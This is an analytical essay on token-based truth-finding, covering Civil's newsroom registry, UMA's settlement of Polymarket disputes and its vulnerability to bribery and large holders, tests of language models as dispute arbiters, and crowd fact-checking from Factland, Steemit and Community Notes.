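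The Council was a sensible answer to the Schelling point problem. Voters who expect an appeal are safest voting the way the Council would rule, and it is better for them to predict how a panel will apply a written constitution than to predict other voters' prejudices. But much of the registry's reliability would then have come from a few respected people, whom readers could have trusted without a token. This resembles the trusted agency that Douceur thought necessary to guard against fake identities.

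The veto would have protected the community only if many people held tokens, and the initial distribution made that harder. Quartz's *The crypto token that wants to save journalism is offering refunds* (2018) reports that Civil offered 34 million of its 100 million tokens for sale. Iles, the company and its media partners held the rest, so outsiders would have had only about a third of the votes even if the sale had sold out. After the sale failed, ConsenSys, Civil's main investor, agreed to buy another $3.5 million worth of tokens. It promised either not to vote with them or to vote in a way that didn't reflect the size of its holding, according to Nieman Lab's *Civil’s token sale has failed. Now what?* (2018). The fairness of the votes then depended on ConsenSys keeping that promise.

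Poynter (2020) reports that Civil's registry rejected some sites for being too commercial or for being advocacy groups in disguise. It is unclear how many sites were rejected, how many token holders voted, and whether the voters or the Council made the decisions. The votes should still be recorded on Ethereum, where the registry ran, but until someone counts them, Civil's registry provides little evidence of whether token holders are good judges of newsrooms.

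The deposits may not have deterred anyone. Newsrooms that joined after the first group received tokens from Civil, and Schiller told Poynter that joining "didn't cost them anything". The tokens also lost most of their value. *How Civil Didn't Save Journalism* (Hobbs, 2020) reports that CVL started trading at $0.23 in March 2019 and stood at about $0.006 in May 2020. A deposit of 1,200 tokens, as in the Courier example, would have fallen from $276 to about $7. By Tabarrok's formula, no voter would then spend more than about $1.40 on checking a newsroom. A falling token price also makes votes cheaper to buy. At the May 2020 price, all 100 million CVL were worth about $600,000 on paper.

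Goldin expected the token's price to follow the quality of the list. The price of Civil's token fell 97% because few people wanted it. Civil had more than 100 member organizations in both March 2019 and June 2020, and nobody seems to have suggested that their trustworthiness had fallen as far as the price.

### The token sale

Civil began selling its CVL token on 18 September 2018, aiming to raise between $8 million and $24 million. It planned a two-week sale but extended it to about a month. With a week to go, 681 investors had put in $1.3 million, of which $1.1 million came from ConsenSys (Fortune (2018)). The sale raised between $1.4 million and $1.5 million in total, and Civil offered refunds.

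Civil said that nearly 3,000 people had bought tokens. The Next Web's *ICO of blockchain platform that wanted to ‘fix’ journalism fails* (2018) reports 1,012 buyers and another 1,738 people who registered but never completed a purchase. The two groups total 2,750, so Civil had probably counted both. Buyers other than ConsenSys had spent about $300 to $400 each.

A second sale in March 2019 also flopped. ConsenSys, which had provided nearly all of Civil's money, was itself in trouble by then and laid off staff in several rounds. Civil stopped paying newsrooms directly in early 2020, and on 2 June Iles announced that the company was closing. He and his team of seven moved to ConsenSys.

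### What happened to the newsrooms

Civil's grants were its most conventional part and worked best. Civil gave its first 14 newsrooms $1 million in unconditional funding, an average of about $71,000 each. Larry Ryckman of The Colorado Sun told Poynter that his site couldn't have got started without Civil, which had also provided technical help. The Sun later became self-supporting through memberships.

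Others ran out of money when the token sale failed to replace the grants. Hmm Daily, a commentary site, closed in July 2019, less than a year after it started. Popula, a magazine of essays and global reporting, laid off its editors but survived on subscriptions, and later led to a cooperative of small publications called the Brick House. Documented, which covers immigration in New York, laid off everyone but its founders. Sludge, an investigative site that had paid five full-time reporters with Civil's money, had only its two founders left by 2020 and relied mainly on members' contributions.

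Hobbs notes that the newsrooms that did well already had an audience. Former Denver Post journalists founded the Sun, and Block Club Chicago continued the local edition of DNAinfo, a news site that had shut down. Both might have survived without Civil, although Ryckman evidently doesn't think so.

### Which explanations hold up

The people involved blamed several things, including a purchase process that required buyers to set up a cryptocurrency wallet and exchange currencies. This clearly drove people away, since most of those who registered never finished. But if all 1,738 people who dropped out after registering had bought as much as the average outsider, Civil would have raised only roughly another $600,000, bringing it to about a quarter of its minimum. Others may have given up before registering. Civil promised that its second sale would be much simpler, but that sale also failed.

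Bad timing is harder to rule out. MEDLab thinks Civil could probably have raised the money a few months earlier, when far less plausible projects were selling tokens easily. That seems right, and more money would have given the newsrooms time. Felipe De La Hoz, who had been Documented's only full-time staff member besides its founders, told Hobbs that it was "basically impossible" for the newsrooms to support themselves within a year. But Po.et sold $10 million of tokens during the boom, and its marketplace still had little success. Both of Civil's sales came after the boom had ended, so we can't tell from them how much of the weak demand was due to the market and how much to Civil.

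The cryptocurrency downturn also hurt Civil's token sale, which failed, and its backup source of funding, a cryptocurrency company that lost money as well.

Schiller described Civil as "overcomplicated and hard to explain", and a product director at The Washington Post, which declined to take part, had worried that readers wouldn't understand it. Complexity probably did discourage people from buying, but the evidence can't separate its effect from those of the bad market and the lack of an obvious benefit for readers, because everyone who decided not to buy faced all three.

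The best-supported explanation is that the tokens didn't address the newsrooms' main problem, a lack of paying readers. When GIJN repeatedly asked Coolidge how the model would bring in new revenue, he talked about governance and said that newsrooms could use any business model they liked, including subscriptions and advertising, which they already had. Daniel Sieberg, a former Civil executive, said the token was "never going to work as a business model", though he said so after Civil had fired him. The Sun, Popula and Sludge kept going on payments from members and subscribers. At Popula, most subscribers paid in ordinary money, some readers asked whether they needed cryptocurrency to subscribe, and the tipping system that its founder built used Ethereum's currency instead of CVL.

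## Paying token holders to decide what is true

Civil's token holders judged whole newsrooms. Other projects have token holders vote on single facts, such as who won an election or whether a company sold an asset, and pay those who vote with the majority. The largest trial of this idea has been in prediction markets, where people bet on events. On Polymarket, the best-known blockchain prediction market, a "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When people disagree about whether it happened, holders of a token called UMA vote on the answer.

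Bets should be easier to settle than news stories because each bet has a written question, a deadline and usually a named source. Traders who would lose money from a wrong answer also have a reason to object.

### What a voter earns

Like registry votes, these systems rely on the truth being the Schelling point, the answer that voters expect each other to choose. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win a prize for picking the faces that most other readers pick. The truth is usually a more obvious choice for voters than any particular face is for those readers.

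UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which documents the voting system, gives the exact payments. Everyone who stakes UMA tokens receives newly issued tokens, however they vote. In addition, each wrong or missed vote costs 0.1% of the voter's stake, and voters on the winning side share what the others lose. If s is a voter's stake, W the total stake on the winning side and L the total stake that voted differently or not at all, one vote changes the voter's holding by

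- +0.001 × s × L / W on the winning side
- −0.001 × s otherwise

Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each, and holders of 16 million of those tokens vote for the winning answer. Carla, who has staked 10,000 tokens, gains $2.50 if she is on the winning side and loses $10 if she isn't. As in a registry vote, she earns the same amount for siding with the majority even if the majority is wrong.

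The payments are also small compared with the work. With $1,000 staked, the difference between winning and losing is $1.25, or about six minutes of work at $12 an hour. The payments are even smaller compared with what a voter could win on a large bet. If Carla would collect $50,000 from a "Yes" result, her expected gain from voting "Yes" exceeds the $12.50 at risk on her 10,000 tokens if her vote has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of deciding the result.

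### When a false result pays

A group that controls the vote can make a false answer official, so controlling the vote has to cost more than the group could earn from a false answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a formula: if attackers need a share α of the stake to control a vote, and a false result would earn them G, the total stake must be worth at least G / α. For UMA, α is 65%, so with $20 million staked, attackers need $13 million of it. They would profit from a false result worth more than $13 million even if they lost every token.

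A majority that lies probably wouldn't lose every token. UMA penalizes whoever is in the minority, so the lying majority keeps its stake and collects the honest voters' penalties. But it risks a fall in the token's price. UMA's *FAQs* argue that this risk is enough to deter an attack, because unstaking takes a week and the token would collapse before the attackers could sell. How well this works depends on how far the price falls. The table shows the result for attackers who hold 13 million tokens at $1 each and gain $5 million from a false answer.

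| Fall in the token's price | Loss on the tokens | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13 million | −$8 million |
| 50% | $6.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| 20% | $2.6 million | +$2.4 million |

The winning bets may cost very little. Liu and colleagues point out that once the real outcome is clear, shares in the wrong outcome trade near zero. At one cent each, $50,000 buys five million of them if enough people are selling.

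Under UMA's own rule, an attacker needs 65% of the staked tokens to control a vote, not 65% of all tokens as UMA says, and large holders who already have enough don't need to buy any. Liu and colleagues compared the stake needed to control a vote with the money still riding on 3,029 Polymarket bets disputed before June 2026. In 24 of them, or under 1%, the possible gain was larger than the stake. The comparison overstates the gain, since attackers would rarely hold every share on the winning side, but it also assumes that they would lose their whole stake, which makes UMA look safer than it is.

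Attackers can also bribe voters, sometimes without paying anything. Suppose voters on the losing side pay a $10 penalty, and attackers promise Carla $20 if she votes for the false answer and it loses. If it loses, she comes out $10 ahead, which is more than the $2.50 she would earn by voting for the truth. If it wins, she is on the winning side and avoids the penalty. She therefore does better by voting for the false answer whatever the others do. If everyone gets the same offer and reasons the same way, the false answer wins and the attackers pay nothing. Voters who care about the token's price or about honesty might refuse.

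### Augur, Kleros and Astraea

Augur, a prediction market that dates from 2015, lets token holders challenge a reported outcome by staking tokens on a different one. If a dispute grows large enough, the whole system splits into rival versions, one for each outcome, and holders must choose which version to move their tokens to. A lying majority could be left with tokens nobody wants if traders follow the honest version. Splitting the market over every disputed bet would ruin it, so this can only be a last resort.

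Kleros, which works like an arbitration court, draws a small jury at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger one on appeal. Random selection makes it harder to know whom to bribe, although people with more tokens are more likely to be drawn. Astraea, a design from 2018, has ordinary voters and "certifiers", who put down larger deposits and choose which statements to vouch for.

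Augur, Astraea and UMA all still pay people for agreeing with each other. Liu and colleagues group them together because, if an attacker controls the vote, none of them has an independent check on whether the answer is true.

### How UMA settles a bet

UMA is an optimistic oracle, designed to avoid votes by accepting an answer backed by a deposit unless someone disputes it in time. Suppose Polymarket had offered a bet on whether the water company opened the dam near Porto without warning on 3 March. The steps below follow Polymarket's documentation as of late November 2026 and UMA's voting rules.

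1. Bruno proposes "Yes" and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute his answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, "Yes" becomes final, and Bruno gets his bond back with a reward.
3. Duarte disputes it, which starts a new round with a new proposal. If nobody disputes the second proposal, it becomes final without a vote.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and argue in UMA's online chat.
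5. Voters have 24 hours to submit a hash of their vote and another 24 to reveal it. They can choose "Yes", "No", an even split between the two, or "too early", which means the proposer answered before the rules allowed it.
6. An answer wins if holders of 65% of all staked tokens agree on it and at least five million tokens take part. Otherwise the vote moves to the next round. After four such delays, the system can delete the question.
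7. Voters who were wrong or absent pay the 0.1% penalty. A proposer or disputer who was wrong loses the bond, and a successful disputer receives half of the proposer's.

In UMA's system, an undisputed answer becomes final in about two hours, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. An emergency procedure can bypass the vote if the voting software fails.

If token holders are settling a bet on whether a company gave warning before opening a dam, they can look up whether the dam opened. It is harder to decide whether a text message sent ten minutes beforehand counts as a warning. That depends on the rules of the bet, and if the rules don't mention text messages, voters have to guess what other voters think "warning" means.

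### How often people dispute an answer

Published dispute rates for UMA range from 0.4% to 1.5%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted every proposal in Polymarket's blockchain records, including second proposals for the same bet. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counted Polymarket bets in October 2025.

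| Source | Disputed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | 558 bets | 140,582 bets | 0.4% |
| *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* | not given | UMA proposals | about 1.5% |

A bet disputed twice adds two disputes to the first count but only one bet to the second. The second count also includes bets that were still open, which nobody could have disputed yet. The 1.5% figure covers UMA proposals in general, so it may include proposals from users other than Polymarket. By any of these counts, at least 98% of answers go through undisputed.

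Large bets seem to account for much of the money involved in disputes. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of disputed bets at $972 million, an average of about $1.7 million per bet. One bet about a suit would make up more than a fifth of the total. Trading volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so the amount at risk was smaller.

An undisputed answer can also be wrong. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written after a bet on an Astros–Dodgers baseball game settled incorrectly, notes that the system relies on someone being available to dispute a wrong proposal. The two-hour dispute window is short for a small bet that few people are watching.

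Most votes are less dramatic than the famous cases suggest. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 1,792 of them (53.93%), voters ruled only that the proposal had come too early. UMA gives the example of someone who, five minutes before the end of the Super Bowl, proposes the Eagles as the winners. Token holders seem able to correct this kind of mistake. The other votes ended in "Yes" (823), "No" (640) or "Unknown" (68).

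### Who holds the votes

UMA's voting power is highly concentrated. Rahman and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in October 2025, found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%. An answer needs 65% of votes, so the top 13 could decide any question, and the top five could block any answer by not voting or voting against it. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people involved may be even smaller.

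Many of the UMA token holders who vote on Polymarket disputes also bet on Polymarket. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

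These findings don't show how many results were wrong. A voter with a small stake and a small bet has little influence, and some voters with a bet surely vote for the correct answer. But the analysis would miss voters who bet from unlinked wallets, so one in five is probably an underestimate.

The voter group UMA.rocks removed a prominent member known as "Scout" over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on bets in which he had money, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders do follow a question closely because they have money on it, while a neutral voter with $1,000 staked has about $1.25 depending on the answer. But traders' knowledge helps the system only if they report it honestly, and a trader with a large bet on the wrong answer has a strong reason not to.

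### A false answer about Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed settling it as "Yes" although there was no qualifying agreement yet. Others disputed the proposal, so it went to a vote. The vote should have been simple, since "too early" was one of the options, but the market settled as "Yes".

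Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure because public evidence showed that the answer was wrong. Polymarket called it an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large UMA holder. Rahman and colleagues cite it in explaining that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer. UMA keeps votes secret until the reveal, but large holders can still announce theirs in the online chat.

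The case also tests the argument that a false result would destroy the token. The attackers, if that is what they were, may have lost some money on their tokens, but Polymarket kept using UMA, so the system that gave the tokens their value survived.

### A suit and a bitcoin sale

The largest disputes have been about wording. In 2025, traders bet on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some said this was a suit, while others pointed out that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match. People proposed both "Yes" and "No" as the outcome and disputed both. The bet had drawn more than $200 million in trading volume by the time it settled as "No".

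Traders accused UMA's large holders of deciding the result of Polymarket's bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied this. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reported that Polymarket was facing a growing backlash from users by August 2025. Manipulation is hard to prove or rule out in this case because photographs showed what Zelensky had worn, and the disagreement was over the meaning of "suit". A voter with money on "No" could sincerely believe that the outfit was not a suit.

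One Polymarket bet asked whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Nobody seriously doubted that the sale took place in May, but the bet's rules left unclear whether it also had to be public by the end of the month.

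Polymarket couldn't override the token vote, but it published a clarification telling voters that confirmation from outside the bet's timeframe did not count, and the bet settled as "No". A version of the same bet with a 30 June deadline had already settled as "Yes", so the sale counted for one bet and not the other, although it took place before both deadlines.

The clarification gave Polymarket considerable power over a decision it had formally handed to others, because voters who want to be in the majority will usually follow an official reading. Clarifications are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 from bet creators, about one for every 120 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, when they are less likely to look like an attempt to change the result.

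Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and another executive in a New York state court on 3 July 2026. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), they say the filing was the bet's designated source and that Polymarket changed the question after the fact. They accuse the company of breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want $1 for each of their "Yes" shares, plus further damages. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the traders win, the court will have held Polymarket responsible for an answer that anonymous token holders gave.

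Similar disputes have continued. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran was stuck on whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

A false answer and an ambiguous question need different remedies. More stake or heavier penalties might have prevented the minerals result, but they wouldn't have helped with the suit, because no voter could be shown to have lied. Clearer rules might have helped there, but Wen and colleagues found it hard to predict which rules would cause trouble. They gave language models the rules of 549 bets that people later disputed and 549 that they didn't, and asked which were which. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports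 or missing evidence. Another reading is that a rule looks clear until an unexpected event exposes a gap in it, since few people would have thought "suit" was a difficult word before the NATO summit.

### Language models as arbiters

Language models could avoid some of these problems, since they have no bets and cost very little. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket bets that had since settled. Each model could search the web for information from before the final decision. It answered every question three times, and the researchers counted the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, while GPT-4o agreed in 78% of cases and its search version in 71%.

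The test treats UMA's answers as correct, so it measures agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. A model that correctly said there was no minerals deal would have been marked wrong. Suppose UMA was wrong in ten of the 259 cases. DeepSeek's true accuracy would be 85.7% if it made the same ten mistakes and 93.4% if it got all ten right, and the test can't show which. The test also doesn't help much with a case like the suit, where agreeing with UMA may only mean guessing how token holders would read a word.

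Some of the 259 answers probably didn't come from a vote. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a settlement. Under Polymarket's rules, such a bet settles without a vote because nobody disputed the second proposal. These cases are probably easier than the ones that reached a vote, so the agreement rate on actual votes may be lower.

Other tests have produced similar figures. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the oracle company Chainlink, in which language models answered 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy. They were more accurate on sports (99.7%) than on politics (84.3%).

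*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three small or older models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market whose staff decide the results. This avoids relying on token votes, although Kalshi's staff can also make mistakes. All three models received the same search results. The best way of combining their answers was right 83.43% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models gave confidently.

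The models also tended to make the same mistakes, which limits how much extra votes can help. Any panel of models has this problem, and so do token holders who all follow the same large voter.

The most useful result came from accepting only the answers that all three models gave with high confidence. These were right 97.87% of the time and covered 47% of the questions, or about 560, with roughly a dozen errors. People would have to settle the rest. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones would probably require less human help with the facts, but someone would still have to write clear rules, choose the model and correct it when it is wrong.

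### Bringing trusted people back

Coplan called the dispute process "messy" in 2026 and indicated that improvements were coming. The basic procedure was still in place in early December, when a bet on wallets linked to bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, went to final review after two disputes, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

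Polymarket now uses automatic price data from Chainlink, rather than UMA, to settle bets on whether a price will go up or down. Hyperliquid, a rival trading platform, settles all of its outcome bets with automated software and data sources fixed in advance. Automatic settlement removes the token vote and much of the room for argument, but it only works for questions that a data source can answer, and the source can still be manipulated. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that traders have moved the price of bitcoin just before short-term bets on it settled.

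Nechepurenko describes one of UMA's newer contracts, ManagedOptimisticOracleV2, which also lets the party that asks a question limit who may propose an answer to a list. Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose, which is compatible with the feature if Polymarket doesn't enforce a list for every bet. Nechepurenko warns that the feature's existence doesn't show how often it has been used. A list of experienced proposers could prevent many of the premature answers that cause over half of the votes. It would not have prevented the minerals result, because others caught the bad proposal and the voters then approved it.

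Liu and colleagues propose a larger change, with a trusted reviewer above the token holders. Their system would work like this:

1. When someone disputes an answer, the system estimates how much a false result could earn, based on the money riding on the bet.
2. It divides that amount by 65% to get the stake it needs, and offers a reward to attract enough voters. A bet with $650,000 at risk would need $1 million of stake. If too few voters commit their tokens, the vote doesn't go ahead.
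3. The vote settles the bet at once, and traders get their money, but the voters' stake stays locked for a further period, such as 48 hours.
4. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds that voters backed a false answer, they lose their stake, which goes toward compensating the traders who lost out.

The system also limits how many bets a voter can secure with the same tokens. A voter with $1 million in tokens could secure either of two bets that each needed $600,000, but not both alone.

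The rewards look affordable. In simulations with data from Polymarket and UMA, 99% of the bets with enough available stake needed a reward of no more than about $120 if checking the answer cost each voter $1 on average. If it cost each voter $4 on average, the figure was about $480, which is still less than one $750 bond.

This design fixes the main flaw in UMA's incentives, because a dishonest majority could lose its stake. But the proof that cheating is unprofitable assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always punishes the right voters. The design therefore depends on the kind of authority that token voting was supposed to replace, much as Civil's registry depended on its Council. A corrupt reviewer could do more damage than a corrupt voter, since it could take honest voters' tokens.

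Kalshi has its own staff decide every bet, but Liu and colleagues argue that a market with a trustworthy reviewer would still need token holders to handle the workload. Disputes on Polymarket passed 1,150 in the first four and a half months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and a reviewer who only hears appeals could leave most of them to the voters. Chepkova notes that outsourcing decisions to token holders also helped Polymarket legally, by strengthening its argument that it was a decentralized offshore system outside the reach of American regulators. A reviewer appointed by Polymarket would weaken that argument.

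Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous bets from their model, citing the Zelenskyy and Strategy bets as examples. The reviewer can take a voter's stake for answering falsely only if the question has a true answer.

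## Crowd fact-checking and reputation with and without a blockchain

Unlike questions in a prediction market, claims on social media rarely come with written rules and deadlines. Someone has to turn a vague post into a statement that people can check, find people willing to check it, and show the result to readers who saw the post. Several projects have tried to do this with tokens and juries, but the largest crowd fact-checking system, Community Notes on the social network X, pays nobody and uses no blockchain.

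### Factland

Evan Hansen, a former Twitter director and editor-in-chief of Wired's website, founded the nonprofit Factland with three colleagues. Schwartz (2024), in *How a Twitter veteran wants to combat disinformation with blockchain*, reports that Hansen saw it as a competitor to Community Notes. If someone posted that the water company near Porto had opened its dam without warning, the process would run like this:

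1. Anyone can submit the post's link with a description of the claim.
2. Users stake Factland's FACT tokens on "true" or "false" and post evidence.
3. Once the stakes reach a threshold, the software invites a random sample of users to serve as an anonymous jury.
4. The winning side, the jurors and whoever supplied the best evidence share the stakes.
5. Factland stores the verdict on a blockchain called Internet Computer. Any website can fetch it through an open interface and show it as a label on the post.

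The last step depends on websites wanting the labels. In October 2024, Factland was still in beta testing, and Hansen hoped to start working on partnerships in 2025.

The juries were also tiny. Keith Axline, another founder, told users on an online forum that three jurors were usually enough to decide a claim, and that some rulings were "clearly wrong". When the team required more jurors, there were no rulings. If 30% of users would misjudge a claim, the majority of a three-person jury gets it wrong about 22% of the time, while the majority of a 101-person jury almost never does. But if 60% of users would misjudge it, a bigger jury makes the wrong verdict more likely. Factland needed many users, and they had to be a reasonable cross-section of the public.

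The betting also had problems. In *Factland UX Scoping Sesh Day 1 Recording*, a transcript of a meeting with design consultants, a team member concedes that users bet on what the jury will decide, not on whether the claim is true. The token voters who settle Polymarket disputes have the same incentive. The team member also says that if nobody bets against a claim, it "just sits there". Few people would stake money on defending a blatant falsehood, so the clearest cases might never get a verdict, which is a serious gap for a fact-checking service.

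Factland's test version couldn't show whether real stakes would make people more careful, because each tester got 1,000 free tokens and a button to reset the balance. The project received $25,000 from the Dfinity Foundation, which supports Internet Computer, while a crowdfunding page raised $23.68 from three people. Hansen told Schwartz that American regulation made it risky to launch a token and that venture investors had shown little interest. According to the consultants' notes, *Problem Statement, Hypotheses, Opportunities*, journalists were wary of cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency users might lack the patience for the work. Factland doesn't appear to have published how many claims it decided or how many people used it, and there is no sign that the token launched.

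### Other token projects

There is even less evidence about Factland's rivals. CheckFirst's *FACT* describes a new blockchain that would pay people in tokens for sending information to organizations to verify. Solana Compass' *FactCheck*, a directory entry, describes a market where users stake digital dollars on whether something has already happened, and AI agents help settle the answer. Neither page gives the number of users or of claims checked. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set out to write specifications for decentralized fact-checking, but W3C closed the group on 21 May 2026.

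Academic designs have often not been tested with real users. Researchers have proposed that writers stake money on their own factual claims and that a paid jury vet them, but they only hypothesized how users would behave. The studies of token-curated registries also relied mostly on mathematical models and simulations. Researchers can use these to find badly designed incentives, as some did, but not to show that enough people would participate.

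### Steemit, where votes pay

Steemit, a blogging site launched in 2016, did attract users. It keeps its posts, votes and payments on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up a writer's followers and earnings without asking the company. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) analyzed 539 million operations by 1.12 million users from March 2016 to August 2018.

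Users gain voting power in proportion to how much of the site's currency, STEEM, they lock up. In August 2018, the blockchain issued about 53,800 new STEEM a day for posts, worth roughly $134,500 at that year's typical price. It split this money among posts according to the weighted votes each received in its first week, with at least 75% of a post's share going to the author and the rest to the voters. As in a token-curated registry, one large holder can outvote hundreds of small ones.

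Early voters also earn more. If B is the weight of the votes already cast, v the weight of the new vote and T the final total, a voter's share of the voters' money is

(√(B + v) − √B) / √T.

If four people with equal stakes vote for a Steemit post, the first gets 50% of the money paid to voters and the last gets 13%. To discourage instant voting, Steemit reduces the payment for votes in the first half hour and gives the difference to the author. Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after publication and again at 30 minutes and three seconds, just after the penalty ended. Hardly anyone can read a blog post in six seconds, so these voters were probably using software to guess which posts would become popular.

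Many votes were apparently for sale. Li and Palanisamy looked for payments whose message contained only a link to the sender's recent post, followed by a vote for that post from the recipient. They found 2.9 million such payments, or 16.17% of all transfers on the site. The busiest seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million. Large holders also rented their voting power to the bots that sold votes. The blockchain made the trades easy to study but didn't prevent them. A reader who saw a post with many votes couldn't tell whether people had liked it or the author had bought the votes.

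Stake also determined who ran the site. Token holders elect 21 "witnesses" to produce the blocks, and 19 of the top 20 had votes from at least two of the three largest voters. In February 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30% of all STEEM. According to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), the witnesses froze his tokens, but Sun won the struggle for control of the witness seats. Opponents copied the blockchain and continued as Hive.

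Steemit still works, on a much smaller scale. *Steem Blockchain 24-Hour Report* (2026) counted 44,931 votes on one day in August 2026, compared with an average of almost 700,000 a day in August 2018. Part of the drop is due to the split with Hive. One account published 799 posts and comments that day, or one every 108 seconds. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) points out that bots are a particular problem on a site like this because they collect rewards that would otherwise go to people.

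Farcaster, a newer social network, lets anyone create tokens and reward schemes, so it doesn't depend on one currency. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye et al., 2025) studied 574,829 of its users and found that most token rewards made people post more, but often failed to improve the quality of posts and sometimes reduced it.

### Free accounts and proof of personhood

Token-weighted voting offers some protection against Sybil attacks, but a reputation score based only on past behavior doesn't. A fraudster can open a hundred accounts, have them approve one another's work for a month and end up with a hundred good reputations. If the site catches one account, she can drop it and open another. The site could deny new accounts any influence at first, but the fraudster can wait out the delay, and it also holds back honest newcomers.

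Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each human exactly one account. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes three aims that are hard to achieve together: preventing duplicate accounts, letting people create an identity without a central authority, and not revealing who they are. *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) compares several attempts. BrightID checks who is connected to whom, since fake accounts tend to form clusters, but a fraudster with enough real contacts may escape detection. Proof of Humanity requires a photo, a video and a recommendation from an existing member, then lets others challenge the entry, but duplicates become harder to spot in a large registry.

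World ID, which began as part of Worldcoin, photographs the user's iris with a device called the Orb. Software turns the picture into a code and compares it with every code already on file. If there is no match, the user gets an ID that other services can accept as proof that the user is a unique person. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) warns that keeping the codes on one central server is a privacy risk, especially if someone links a leaked copy to other data. People can't change their irises after a leak as they would a stolen password. The paper proposes splitting the codes among several computers that can search for a match together without any of them having access to a complete code.

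That system is designed to handle tens of millions of codes and ten checks per second. Even if many people signed up, that wouldn't show how many use World ID to rate or vote, and none of the fact-checking projects above reports using it.

A unique iris also doesn't prove that its owner still controls the account. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) cites reports that Worldcoin identities were on sale in bulk on the black market. If an identity costs $20, a hundred votes cost $2,000, which might be cheap for someone trying to discredit a news story during an election.

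### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began as a small American pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes with sources under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. To do this, its program predicts each rating as

baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

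The baseline is the average tendency to call notes helpful. The rater term is high for someone who likes nearly every note. The viewpoints are numbers the program infers from past ratings. No one labels raters as conservative, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that the numbers align closely with politics, from negative on the left to positive on the right. The note term is the approval left after the program accounts for everything else, and it has to pass a threshold.

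Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and a viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. For each note, the program picks the note term and note viewpoint that minimize

sum of squared prediction errors + 5 × (note term)² + (note viewpoint)².

The last two parts penalize large values. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the other, the same ratio as in X's original design, so the program attributes approval to shared politics where possible.

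| Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|
| 40 helpful, all from the left | −0.41 | 0.08 |
| 30 helpful from the left, 10 not helpful from the right | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| 20 helpful from the left, 20 helpful from the right | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 helpful from the left, 4 helpful from the right | 0 | 0.31 |

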